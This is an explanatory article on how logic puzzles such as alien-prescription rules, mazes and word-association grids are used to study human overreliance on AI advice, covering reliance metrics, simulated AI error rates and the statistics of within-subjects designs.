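# Logic puzzles as a within-subjects testbed for studying human reliance on AI advice

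## What the studies measure, with one puzzle worked through

Researchers in human-computer interaction and psychology study how people rely on AI advice. They look at the common arrangement in which software recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision, as when a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis or a programmer reads a suggested line of code. They want to know when people adopt or override such suggestions, and how often either choice is a mistake. These mistakes can have serious consequences. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) gives the example of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up.

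In the basic experiment, a participant answers a series of questions. An AI recommends an answer to each, but some of its recommendations are wrong, and only the experimenter knows which ones. Often the AI is simulated, meaning that the experimenters write the advice themselves, or have a program generate it at a chosen error rate, and present it as an AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this practice in 7 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Many experimenters also use logic puzzles instead of medical or legal questions, mostly for experimental control.

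Reliance here means giving the AI's answer as one's own final answer, whether or not it is right. This behavior is distinct from trust, which is a feeling, so a person may distrust a system and still copy its answer. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

### The alien-prescription puzzle

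*Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and Doshi-Velez, 2023) introduced a puzzle in which the participant plays a doctor on shift and prescribes one medicine to each of a series of sick aliens. Swaroop and colleagues used the puzzle again in two larger experiments, published in 2024. The alien described here comes from those experiments.

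The screen shows a list of the alien's observed symptoms and a "treatment plan", a set of rules unique to that alien. Some rules lead from symptoms to a medicine. Others lead from symptoms to an intermediate symptom, which the solver may then use as if it were on the list. A medicine is correct if the alien meets every condition in its rule. If two medicines are correct, the better one uses more of the observed symptoms.

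This alien is thirsty and vomiting, and has bloating, a migraine and brain fog. It has eight rules:

| Conditions | Result | Does this alien qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath, seizures, brain fog or neck pain | Broken bones (intermediate) | Yes, through brain fog |
| Brain fog or slurred speech; plus slurred speech, seizures or sleepiness; plus bloating | Fast heart rate (intermediate) | No, the middle condition fails |
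| Seizures, shortness of breath, brain fog or confusion | Low blood pressure (intermediate) | Yes, through brain fog |
| Shortness of breath, sleepiness or aching joints | Stimulants | No |
| Migraine; plus thirst; plus bloating; plus low blood pressure | Tranquilizers | Yes |
| Shortness of breath, aching joints, jaundice or confusion | Antibiotics | No |
| Broken bones or seizures; plus thirst; plus vomiting or aching joints | Vitamins | Yes |
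| Neck pain, rash or jaundice; plus slurred speech or rash | Laxatives | No |

The first step is to work out the intermediate symptoms. Brain fog alone is enough to establish both broken bones and low blood pressure. The rule for fast heart rate isn't satisfied, and no medicine depends on that symptom, so working through the rule doesn't help the solver.

The alien meets all four conditions for tranquilizers. It has migraine, thirst and bloating, and low blood pressure follows from its brain fog, so this medicine uses four observed symptoms. Vitamins use three: brain fog (by way of broken bones), thirst and vomiting. Stimulants and antibiotics each require one symptom from a short list, and the alien has none of those symptoms. Laxatives fail on both of their conditions. Tranquilizers are therefore the best answer, vitamins are correct but worse, and the other three medicines are wrong.

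The AI's advice appears in a red box with a one-line reason. For this alien, it recommends tranquilizers because of low blood pressure. The reason is true and quick to check, but it doesn't show that tranquilizers are the best medicine. If the AI had recommended vitamins because of broken bones, that reason would also have been true, and a participant who checked it against the vitamins rule would have found no error. To notice the better medicine, the participant would also have had to work through the tranquilizers rule. Swaroop and colleagues included second-best medicines because people can overrely on a passable answer more easily than on a plainly wrong one.

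The puzzles come in easy and hard versions that look alike. In one hard example, the rule for the best medicine uses fewer of the alien's symptoms than the rules for its rivals do, and a participant has to check many of those rivals before ruling them out.

The best medicine earns 1 point, a correct but worse one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. In the 2024 experiments the simulated AI had a 60 per cent chance of recommending the best medicine on each question, a 20 per cent chance of recommending the second-best and a 20 per cent chance of recommending a wrong one. Its average score is therefore

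0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.70.

The first two recommendations were always the best ones, because earlier work had found that people who see errors early come to distrust the AI. The team adjusted the odds for the remaining recommendations to keep the average at 0.70.

A participant who copies the AI every time thus scores about 0.70 without reading any of the rules. Whether copying is a bad idea depends on what the participant would have scored alone. Complementarity means that a person with AI advice scores higher than both the person alone and the AI alone. Someone who scores 0.60 alone and 0.68 with the AI has improved, but has still done worse than the AI alone. With a score of 0.75, the same person would have reached complementarity.

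A participant who rejects a recommendation of tranquilizers and prescribes vitamins underrelies and loses half a point. A participant who accepts a recommendation of vitamins overrelies, even though vitamins are a correct medicine, because Swaroop and colleagues treat second-best advice as faulty. If the AI recommends laxatives and the participant prescribes stimulants, the participant has relied appropriately by rejecting wrong advice but still scores zero. Appropriate reliance and accuracy can differ in this way because there are five medicines to choose from. In a task with only two options they would be the same number, since rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one.

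### Where the aliens came from

The alien puzzles predate the studies that added a fallible adviser. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied which features make a machine's explanation hard for people to use. They wrote explanations by hand as decision sets, the lists of if-then rules that some machine-learning methods produce, and they needed a subject nobody knew anything about beforehand. One version of their task, about alien meals, was meant to feel low-risk, and another, about alien medicines, was meant to feel high-risk. Each question was supposedly about a different alien, to discourage people from generalising from one to the next. An earlier paper, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), already has rules in this style, including one by which spinach or chocolate gives an alien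 gas.

Participants worked out the system's recommendation from the rules, checked a given recommendation against them, or judged whether the verdict would change if one observation changed. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and kept 367 after practice questions and other checks. Newly defined concepts, which are names for sets of conditions that later rules refer to, slowed people the most, by about 20 seconds. Longer explanations added about 10 seconds. None of the variations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers attributed this to having asked people to be fast but accurate, so that any difficulty appeared in the response times.

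The intermediate symptoms in the prescription puzzle are the same device as those newly defined concepts. Swaroop's group took the feature that had slowed people down the most, put it into every puzzle, and also used it as the AI's stated reason. The task changed too: Lage's participants had to correctly read rules that were the machine's explanation, whereas Swaroop's participants are given rules that are the facts of the case, and the AI can be wrong about them.

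### When the advice appears, and who gets which condition

In the AI-before format, the red box appears with the question from the start. In the AI-after format, the participant first picks a medicine unaided, then sees the box and may change the answer. Suppose a participant would choose vitamins without help but follows the AI's advice to choose tranquilizers. With AI-after, the experimenter records the first answer, the advice and the switch. With AI-before, the experimenter has only the final answer, tranquilizers, and can't tell whether the participant worked it out or copied it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer first and 4 showed the advice with the question; some did both.

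Experiments with the alien puzzle have used all three standard ways of assigning conditions to participants. Some of the 2023 pilots used a within-subjects design, in which each participant goes through every condition. Participants spent half the session with one kind of AI assistance and half with none, in random order. The second 2024 experiment used a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one condition. It had eight groups, one for each combination of four assistance conditions and the presence or absence of time pressure. The first 2024 experiment used a mixed design. Each participant kept one assistance condition throughout but alternated between five-minute blocks with and without on-screen timers, so time pressure varied within participants and assistance varied between them. Swaroop and colleagues tested the same question about time pressure in both 2024 experiments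 and got different answers.

(Confusingly, one of their assistance conditions is also called Mixed. In it, the participant gets no AI, AI-before or AI-after at random on each question. The name has nothing to do with the mixed design.)

### The overreliance rate and its weak point

The main measure in these experiments is a fraction:

overreliance rate = faulty recommendations that the final answer matches ÷ all faulty recommendations.

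At roughly a minute per alien, a 20-minute session has about 20 puzzles, and about 8 of them come with faulty advice. A participant whose final answers match 4 of those 8 recommendations has an overreliance rate of 50 per cent. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement, because the formula leaves out correct advice and someone who rejects every recommendation scores zero. Underreliance needs its own rate, the number of correct recommendations rejected divided by the total number of correct recommendations.

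A participant's answer can match the AI's wrong answer even if they didn't rely on it. For example, a hypothetical participant who never looks at the red box might, working alone, pick the best medicine 55 per cent of the time, the second-best 30 per cent, and each of the three wrong ones 5 per cent. They would then agree with the AI by coincidence 30 per cent of the time when it recommends the second-best medicine, and 5 per cent of the time when it recommends a wrong one. Half of the faulty advice is of each kind, so their measured overreliance rate would be 17.5 per cent, even though they never relied on the AI. Including the second-best medicine makes the puzzle a sharper test of careless checking, but it also makes this problem worse, because choosing that medicine is the mistake people tend to make unaided.

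Comparing conditions partly solves this problem. If accidental agreement is equally common in both, a difference in overreliance rates still suggests a difference in reliance. But a condition that causes people to make more mistakes on the puzzle itself, as hurrying them might, will also increase accidental agreement.

The AI-after format allows a more direct remedy, since the first answer is on record. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two ratios that use it, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) applies them to people judging whether reviews are genuine:

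relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

If a participant starts out wrong on five puzzles where the AI is right, and corrects three of them, relative AI reliance is 0.6. Both ratios exclude cases where the person and the AI were both wrong from the start. Raees and Papangelis set out how the competing schemes classify each combination of first answer, advice and final answer, and the schemes differ on these cases, among others. When the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong, the traditional scheme counts this as overreliance, Schemmer's leaves it out, and a third scheme, from Cabitza and colleagues, labels it "detrimental reliance".

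Leaving the case out isn't obviously right either. A participant who picked vitamins and then saw the AI recommend vitamins may have stopped checking because the AI agreed, and that is an effect of the advice. The ratios also require a lot of data. The invented participant above would answer correctly at first on only four or five of the eight puzzles with faulty advice, which is very few for estimating one person's relative self-reliance.

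### Relying too much, or relying in the wrong places

Even when a study records people's first answers, these measures classify each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this leads to contradictions. For example, people may do better with an AI than alone, but worse than the AI would have done by itself. This looks like underreliance, because they would have gained by following the AI more. Yet researchers who examine such data question by question have found that most of the lost points come from accepting wrong advice, which is overreliance by the usual definition.

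Their way out is to separate how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses the occasions. They define the reliance level as a probability that applies only where the person's own answer and the AI's answer differ:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer, given that AI's answer ≠ own answer).

Where the two agree, there is nothing to choose between, and the accidental matches of the previous section no longer count. Guo and colleagues then compare real participants with an imaginary, perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the question and both answers and picks one of the two. Four average scores matter:

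- the baseline, R₀, which is the better of always following the AI and always following the person
- the benchmark, R, which is what the rational decision-maker gets by choosing case by case
- Rᵐ, the best score a rational decision-maker could get if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the participant did
- B, what the participant actually scored.

The gap Δ = R − R₀ is the most that combining the two sources of advice can add. Reliance loss is (R − Rᵐ)/Δ, the share of that gap lost by following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss is (Rᵐ − B)/Δ, the share lost by following it on the wrong questions.

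An invented example with simple right-or-wrong scoring makes the difference plain. Two participants, Ana and Ben, each face 20 puzzles. On 10 of them their own first answer and the AI's agree and are right. On the other 10 they disagree, with the AI right on 6 and the participant right on 4. The participant alone would score 14 and the AI alone 16, so the baseline is 16. Someone who always knew which answer to take would score 20, which makes Δ equal to 4 points. (Totals work as well as averages here.)

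Ana follows the AI on all 10 disagreements. Ben follows it on 6, which is the ideal number, but the AI is right on only 4 of those.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 100% | 60% |
| Score (B) | 16 | 16 |
| Best score possible at that reliance level (Rᵐ) | 16 | 20 |
| Reliance loss | 1 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 1 |
| Conventional overreliance rate | 100% | 50% |

Ana and Ben have the same score but different problems. Ana follows the AI too readily. Ben's overall rate of following is already right, so a warning to trust the AI less would not help him unless it also helped him see which recommendations were bad. Judged by the conventional rate, Ben appears to have the same problem as Ana to a lesser degree.

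Participants in real studies can behave much like Ben. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people overrely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but they lost very little by doing so and much more through poor discrimination. Nearly every question in such a study is unique, so a benchmark fitted to the data comes out too high and exaggerates the losses. Guo's team repeated the calculation with similar questions grouped together, a method that errs on the low side, and their conclusions held.

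In another of their reanalyses, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than they were that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so no participant could have shown much complementarity. Swaroop and colleagues avoided this problem in their pilots by setting the AI's score close to that of unaided participants.

The distinction also matters when interpreting a rise in accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent, a borderline result (the 95 per cent interval runs from no effect to 33 per cent). But the effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper includes a warning against taking the gain as evidence that people had become better at telling the two apart. If an AI is right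 more often than not, following it more will usually raise a person's score, whether or not they can tell right advice from wrong.

Guo's framework needs the person's unaided answer. AI-after supplies this, but AI-before does so only if participants also solve the same questions without help. The framework also limits the decision-maker to choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this fits badly where answers lie on a continuous scale, and it can fail in the alien puzzle too. A participant who first chose stimulants, saw the AI recommend vitamins, then went back over the rules and found tranquilizers would score 1 on a question where the framework's perfectly rational decision-maker could score at most 0.5.

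## Why researchers use puzzles, and what each kind of puzzle fixes

To compute any of these measures, an experimenter has to know which recommendations were wrong, which can be hard or impossible in real decisions. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail because of a risk score never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. People also disagree about whether an online comment is toxic. A logic puzzle has a right answer, or in the aliens' case a ranking of answers, and the experimenter knows it before anyone takes part.

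### What puzzles make possible, and what they cost

The drawback of a known answer is that nothing is ambiguous. Everything a participant needs is on the screen, so a patient participant can always find the right answer alone and prove that bad advice is wrong. Many real tasks are different. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments in the field, describes "discovery" tasks, in which the truth depends on an outside process such as a disease or a defendant's later behaviour. In these tasks a model may find patterns that people can't see, and its user has to guess whether a strange pattern is real or a fluke of the data. The alien puzzle can't reproduce that situation, so it can only show how people handle errors they could have caught.

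Puzzles also require little prior knowledge, so researchers can recruit participants online. Most of the studies that Lai and colleagues surveyed used high-stakes subjects such as criminal justice and medicine, but few had experts as participants. A layperson is a poor substitute for a judge when predicting who will reoffend, but a maze study doesn't need experts. Some people still can't do the tasks. In Swaroop and colleagues' 2024 alien experiments, 44 of the 207 people who started the first failed the practice questions, as did 75 of 403 in the second, so the results describe people who can follow nested rules. Those people also had only the rules to judge the AI's advice by, whereas a radiologist can draw on expertise and may doubt a suggested diagnosis because it doesn't fit the hundreds of scans she has read.

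Experimenters can also make puzzles harder or easier at will, which is difficult with ordinary text. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes two early studies that asked people questions about Wikipedia passages, with one paragraph as the easy version and five as the hard one. The effects the team expected didn't appear to be large, and they stopped early. One reason was that five paragraphs weren't much harder than one. In one of the studies, at least 7 of the 17 people who had the long version without explanations wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched for the answer. The team then switched to mazes, where a bigger grid takes more work to solve.

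A program can also generate as many mazes of the same size as an experimenter wants, which matters a great deal when each participant needs a new but equivalent set of questions for every condition. The drawback is that the items are unconnected, so a participant never returns to an earlier one the way a doctor sees a patient again and finds out whether the treatment worked.

The alien patients aren't real, either, so participants' mistakes harm no one. Swaroop and colleagues tried to make up for this by asking participants to act like doctors, stressing how important it was to treat patients correctly, and offering $3 to the top performer in each condition. This may make participants try harder, but it doesn't make them afraid of harming someone. Lai and colleagues cite an argument that trust can only be studied where people have something to lose, and they warn that findings about reliance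 at low risk may not hold at high risk. Vasconcelos and colleagues also report that a few participants found the mazes fun. Enjoyment gives people a reason to solve a maze themselves that they wouldn't have when processing their fortieth insurance claim of the day.

### Seven kinds of puzzle compared

Some experimenters have used quite different kinds of puzzles, and the choice of puzzle affects what they can measure. The last column of the table is the most relevant to studying reliance.

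| Puzzle | What the design fixes | What it leaves to the participant | Work needed to check the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien prescriptions | All the facts, and the value of each answer | How far to look beyond the first medicine that works | Little to show that a medicine is correct, much to show that it is the best |
| Ordering puzzles (put six objects in sequence from clues) | One valid order out of 720 | Which clue to start from, and when to ask for help | Little for a complete order, much for the position of one object |
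| Mazes | One true exit, and the size of the grid | The search route | Depends on whether the AI shows its path |
| Visual matrices (find the missing piece of a pattern) | The options, with almost no reading | Working out a rule that nobody states | About as much as solving the puzzle |
| Law-school-test questions | The passage, the options and an official answer | Reading skill, vocabulary, how much of the passage to read | About as much as answering the question |
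| Cognitive reflection test (trick questions) | A tempting wrong answer | Whether to stop and think, and whether the question is familiar | A few seconds of arithmetic |
| Word-association grids | The words, and whether a theme is present | General knowledge, and how much evidence is enough | Moderate, since false leads are built in |

The cognitive reflection test is good for studying whether people stop to think but awkward for measuring reliance on AI advice. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once as the price of the ball, but the answer is five. An AI that recommends ten cents is therefore recommending what many people would have answered anyway. Second-best medicines cause the same problem in the alien puzzle. The bat-and-ball question is also famous, and the original test had only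 three questions.

Experimenters disagree about how many answers a puzzle should offer. Vasconcelos and colleagues rejected yes-or-no tasks because someone guessing at random would match the AI's wrong answer half the time, compared with a quarter of the time in a maze with four exits. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) chose yes-or-no answers because its statistical analysis requires two kinds of error, a wrong yes and a wrong no. Each choice suits its purpose, but the overreliance rates from two such tasks aren't comparable.

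### The maze experiments

Several earlier experiments had found that adding an explanation to an AI's recommendation didn't reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, whether checking the AI's answer is worth the effort. This differed from the common reading that people are mentally lazy, or that the mere presence of an explanation makes them trust the AI. If reading the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, it doesn't make checking easier, and people will keep copying the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that this had happened with the law-test questions in Bansal's experiment, where the explanations were complicated too. On this view, an explanation should help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

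Each maze had a start and four exits, and the participant had to pick the true exit. The easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. Six online workers first tried the mazes without help. The researchers dropped any easy maze that one of the six got wrong, and any medium or hard maze that all six got right.

A simulated AI recommended an exit. In some conditions it also gave an explanation, which came in four forms:

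- a highlighted path drawn on the maze from the start to the recommended exit
- written directions ("left, up, right, up...") beside the maze
- a highlighted path that stopped at the first wall it crossed
- a highlighted path that turned blue after crossing a wall.

When the AI was wrong, its path always went through a wall, so a participant who traced the path could be certain of the error without solving the maze.

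The first study had 340 participants. Half did easy and medium mazes, and the other half did only hard ones. Within each half, some saw highlighted paths and others saw only the recommendation. People who saw only the recommendation overrelied on the AI more on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting made no measurable difference on easy mazes, as the team had predicted, or on medium ones, where they had predicted an improvement. On hard mazes it reduced overreliance and, in an unplanned analysis, also raised accuracy.

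The second study compared written directions with highlighting. Both contain the same route, but tracing written directions through a 50-by-50 grid is tedious. People overrelied more with written directions on medium and hard mazes. Written directions did not measurably reduce overreliance compared with no explanation. This is the most convincing of the comparisons because only the effort needed to use the information changes.

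For the third study, the team tested the two more obvious kinds of highlighting on hard mazes. Paths that stopped at the wall did better than no explanation, but not clearly better than ordinary highlighting. Nobody overrelied when the paths turned blue, but only 15 people saw those paths, and each received three wrong recommendations, for a total of 45 decisions. Turning the path blue also comes close to telling people that the AI is wrong. The result shows that participants didn't copy answers they knew to be false, which rules out pure obedience but provides little evidence about any explanation that a real system could produce.

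The fourth study varied the reward instead of the effort. The 114 participants each earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They overrelied less at the higher rate. Explanations also reduced overreliance, and in the team's statistical models their effect was more than twice that of the fiftyfold pay increase. Vasconcelos and colleagues had each person experience both rates because people judge money against a reference point. That is a good reason to use a within-subjects design, but it also means that part of the effect may come from the contrast between the two rates. Someone who only ever earned 50 cents a maze might not have tried as hard.

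The last study, with 76 people, measured how much pay they would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's recommendation for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for 50. If they turned down the explanation, the next offer for using it rose to 75 credits. If they then accepted, it fell to 62.5. After five choices, the gap between the final offer and 100 credits was taken as the explanation's value to that person. People gave up about 17 credits more for highlighting on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. Nineteen credits were worth just under 2 cents.

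The five studies had 731 participants in all, but some studies reused groups from earlier ones. The second study's highlighting group is the one from the first, and the third study added only 31 new people to groups the team had already tested. Participants who did hard mazes in the first three studies saw only three wrong recommendations each, so each person's overreliance rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. This makes the individual rates very rough, though the group averages are still informative.

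The larger doubt is about the explanations. A highlighted path amounts to a proof, and any gap in it is visible. Most real explanations only list what influenced the model, such as the words or image regions that counted most, which can look reasonable even when the answer is wrong. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024) reports nearly the opposite result from an experiment with 200 people and explanations of this type. The explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions, but the benefit vanished as decisions got harder, and on the hardest ones they may even have increased overreliance.

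The two findings are compatible. You can see that a suggested path runs through a wall even if you can't solve the maze, so showing the path helps most when you can't. You can only spot a problem in a list of influential features if you already have a good idea of the answer. Explanations of the first type are easy to write for puzzles, so puzzle studies probably make explanations in general look more useful than they are. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos, the lead author, acknowledges that developers have few methods for producing explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task itself, and suggests that they develop more.

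In a later puzzle experiment, De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) asked 264 people to find the shortest route through a network of points joined by lines of different lengths. Everyone saw a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. According to the abstract of their paper, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced overreliance, which the team attributed to people having to think about the missing part. So making advice easier to check isn't the only way to get people to check it.

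### Word grids and the amount of evidence people require

Benk and Miller used a puzzle to look for an effect that accuracy scores don't measure. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in each grid of 16 words. The grids came from a collection of word-association puzzles that include deliberately misleading words. One group had no AI. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had a "hypothesis-driven" system, which let them explore the evidence for and against a theme but never recommended an answer.

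The analysis uses signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before saying yes. Let H be the share of real themes that a person accepts, and F the share of false themes that the person accepts. Z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that Z(0.5) = 0. Then

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

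Suppose two people each judge equal numbers of real and false themes. One accepts 69 per cent of the real themes and 7 per cent of the false ones, and the other accepts 93 per cent and 31 per cent. Both are right 81 per cent of the time and have a d′ of 2. But the first has a threshold of +0.5 and errs mostly by rejecting real themes, while the second has a threshold of −0.5 and errs mostly by accepting false ones. If they were judging whether suspects' files match a crime, the second person would accuse far more innocent people.

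Benk and Miller's five groups differed significantly in threshold, but not in accuracy or sensitivity. Compared with the group that had no AI, the threshold was 0.19 lower in the group with a plain recommendation, 0.34 lower with an added explanation and 0.21 lower with the exploration tools. It was 0.09 lower in the hypothesis-driven group, but that difference could be due to chance. The hypothesis-driven group was also the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per grid, compared with 28.9 for the group with a plain recommendation.

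Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but even the group with the largest shift still leaned towards saying no, because the baseline threshold was very strict (1.16). Whether a lower threshold is worse depends on which kind of mistake does more harm, and researchers can't determine that from a word grid. The difference between the two styles of AI is also less certain than it looks, because the plain-recommendation and hypothesis-driven groups differ by only 0.10, and each comparison with the control group has a standard error of 0.06. The evidence is stronger for the claim that recommendations with explanations make people more inclined to say yes.

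Benk and Miller also report that experts were as susceptible as novices. Their experts were ordinary participants who knew more about this sort of puzzle. That knowledge improved sensitivity and left the threshold unchanged, but this does not establish how expertise affects forensic analysts.

### Choosing how often the AI is wrong

Lai and colleagues list 11 studies in which the researchers made up the AI's output. This saves them from building a model and lets them decide how often the AI errs and on which questions. In most of the experiments described here, the researchers set the AI's accuracy between 70 and 80 per cent.

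One reason is that researchers need errors to study. At 80 per cent accuracy, a session of 30 easy and medium mazes contained six wrong recommendations, whereas at 98 per cent it would usually contain one or none.

Researchers also try to keep the AI about as good as the participants. If it is far better, people can do well by copying it, and a high score no longer distinguishes someone who judged the advice well from someone who accepted it without checking. People in the maze pilots were right 83.5 per cent of the time, so Vasconcelos and colleagues set their AI at 80 per cent. Benk and Miller used real recommendations from GPT-4, generated in advance and calibrated to be right 70 per cent of the time. The match isn't always so close. In the first 2024 alien experiment, people without AI scored about 0.58, well below the AI's 0.70.

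A simulated AI also lets researchers remove clues about the AI's reliability. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the errors evenly over mazes with short, medium and long solutions, so that participants wouldn't notice a pattern. They didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, and after the training phase they stopped telling them whether their answers were right. These precautions keep people's opinion of the AI steady, but they also remove information that real users depend on. A programmer who uses the same assistant every day may learn that it is good at short functions and bad at dates. When errors are placed randomly, participants have no such pattern to learn and can only catch errors by checking each answer. Lai and colleagues warn more generally that realistic model behaviour is hard to imitate by hand, and that a poor imitation can make a study's results invalid.

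At the other extreme, some researchers use an AI that is always right. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), participants used clues to put six objects in order. For a small penalty, they could have such an AI reveal the position of one object or, in another condition, three. Wu and colleagues wanted to know how the amount of help affects learning, and an early mistake by the AI could have confounded the result by changing how much people trusted it. Overreliance, as defined here, can't be observed in this design because there is no wrong advice to follow, but the design can still show whether people lean on help so much that they learn less.

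### What a weak adviser can teach when strong ones exist

The error rates in these experiments are not estimates of what software can do. A short program can put six objects in order by testing all 720 possible orders against the clues, and equally simple programs can solve mazes and work through an alien's treatment plan without mistakes. GPT-4's errors on word grids were real, since those puzzles depend on loose associations and general knowledge. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its record on these grids doesn't show how a current model would do.

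Experimenters use a weak adviser so that each participant sees more wrong recommendations. If a real assistant were right 95 per cent of the time, a researcher would need about 160 puzzles to see how one person handles eight wrong recommendations, which at a minute each would take over two and a half hours. Swaroop and colleagues got eight from about 20 puzzles. Using a weak adviser is a reasonable way to test whether one screen layout makes errors easier to spot than another, and the second maze study is a good example.

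Testing people with a weak AI is a poor way to estimate how often they would miss the errors of a better one, and Vasconcelos's account of checking suggests why. Suppose a maze is worth 50 cents and checking always turns a wrong answer into a right one. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a check is worth 10 cents on average. If it is wrong one time in fifty, a check is worth 1 cent. Someone who needs at least 5 cents to make checking worth the effort will check the weak AI every time and never check the strong one. Their overreliance rate would go from zero to 100 per cent, even though they would make fewer mistakes overall with the strong AI than by working alone. None of the maze studies varied the AI's accuracy to test this, and the reasoning depends on people having a fair idea of how good the AI is. If it is correct, experiments with a weak AI will tend to understate the share of errors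 that people miss when the AI is usually right.

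## The statistics of comparing people with themselves

People differ a lot in how well they do logic puzzles, and those differences can easily hide the effect of a small change to the AI's advice. Within-subjects comparisons are useful for this reason. Examples include Swaroop's timed and untimed blocks and the two pay rates in the fourth maze study.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a clearer layout for the advice raises scores on the alien puzzle. Two invented participants, Carla and Dev, each spend half a session with the old layout and half with the new one.

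| | Old layout | New layout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.78 | 0.83 | +0.05 |
| Dev | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |

Carla is much better at the task than Dev, but her skill raises both of her scores equally, so it cancels when the experimenter subtracts one from the other. If Carla had used only the old layout and Dev only the new one, the new layout would have looked worse by 0.23.

The experimenter doesn't need to know whether the skill comes from reading speed, patience or a good night's sleep, as long as it is the same in both halves. But if the new layout helped Carla by 0.10 and Dev not at all, subtraction wouldn't remove that difference. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, distinguish these two kinds of variation. When everyone goes through both conditions, differences in people's general level no longer add to the error, but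 differences in how people respond to the condition still do.

### How many people each design needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of people's scores within one condition, and ρ the correlation between a person's two scores. The variance of one person's difference is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², or 2σ²(1 − ρ). Averaging over n people divides this by n:

within-subjects variance = 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n.

In a between-subjects design, N people split into two equal groups. Each group's average has a variance of σ²/(N/2), and the two variances add up:

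between-subjects variance = 4σ² / N.

The square root of either variance is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. Experimenters often plan for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the effect then has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With a standard deviation of 0.15, an effect of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.5, the two designs need

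n = 2.8² × 2 × 0.15² × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 71 people

N = 2.8² × 4 × 0.15² / 0.05² ≈ 282 people.

A between-subjects design needs 2/(1 − ρ) times as many people as a within-subjects design, where ρ is the correlation between each person's two scores. Even if the scores were uncorrelated, the within-subjects design would need only half as many people, about 141, because it measures everyone twice. A higher correlation reduces that number further, to 28 at ρ = 0.8.

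A correlation of 0.5 may be optimistic. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, calculated the equivalent quantity for 30 outcomes from published studies, mostly in political science, and found a median of about 0.27. With that correlation, the example needs 103 people. The correlation would also be lower for overreliance rates based on a handful of faulty recommendations, because they are noisier than average scores.

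The comparison between 71 and 282 slightly overstates the advantage of the within-subjects design. In a session of 20 puzzles, each of the 71 people does 10 in each condition, but the calculation assumes that each of the 282 does only 10 in total, when they could also do 20. If half of the variance in 10-puzzle scores comes from stable skill and half from chance, doubling the number of puzzles halves the chance part, and the between-subjects design needs about 212 people. The within-subjects design then saves two-thirds of the sessions instead of three-quarters.

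People who quit can reduce the saving further. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the expected gains assume the choice of design doesn't affect the sample size. Someone who leaves after the first half of a session has no second score to subtract.

### What random assignment and large samples do instead

A between-subjects experimenter can't subtract skill, so they rely on assigning people to layouts at random. Neither group then has an advantage on average, but any particular pair of groups will still differ in skill. In the example, the stable part of people's skill has a standard deviation of about 0.11. With 10 people in each group, the groups' average skill will typically differ by about 0.05, which is as large as the effect. With 141 in each, the typical difference is about 0.013.

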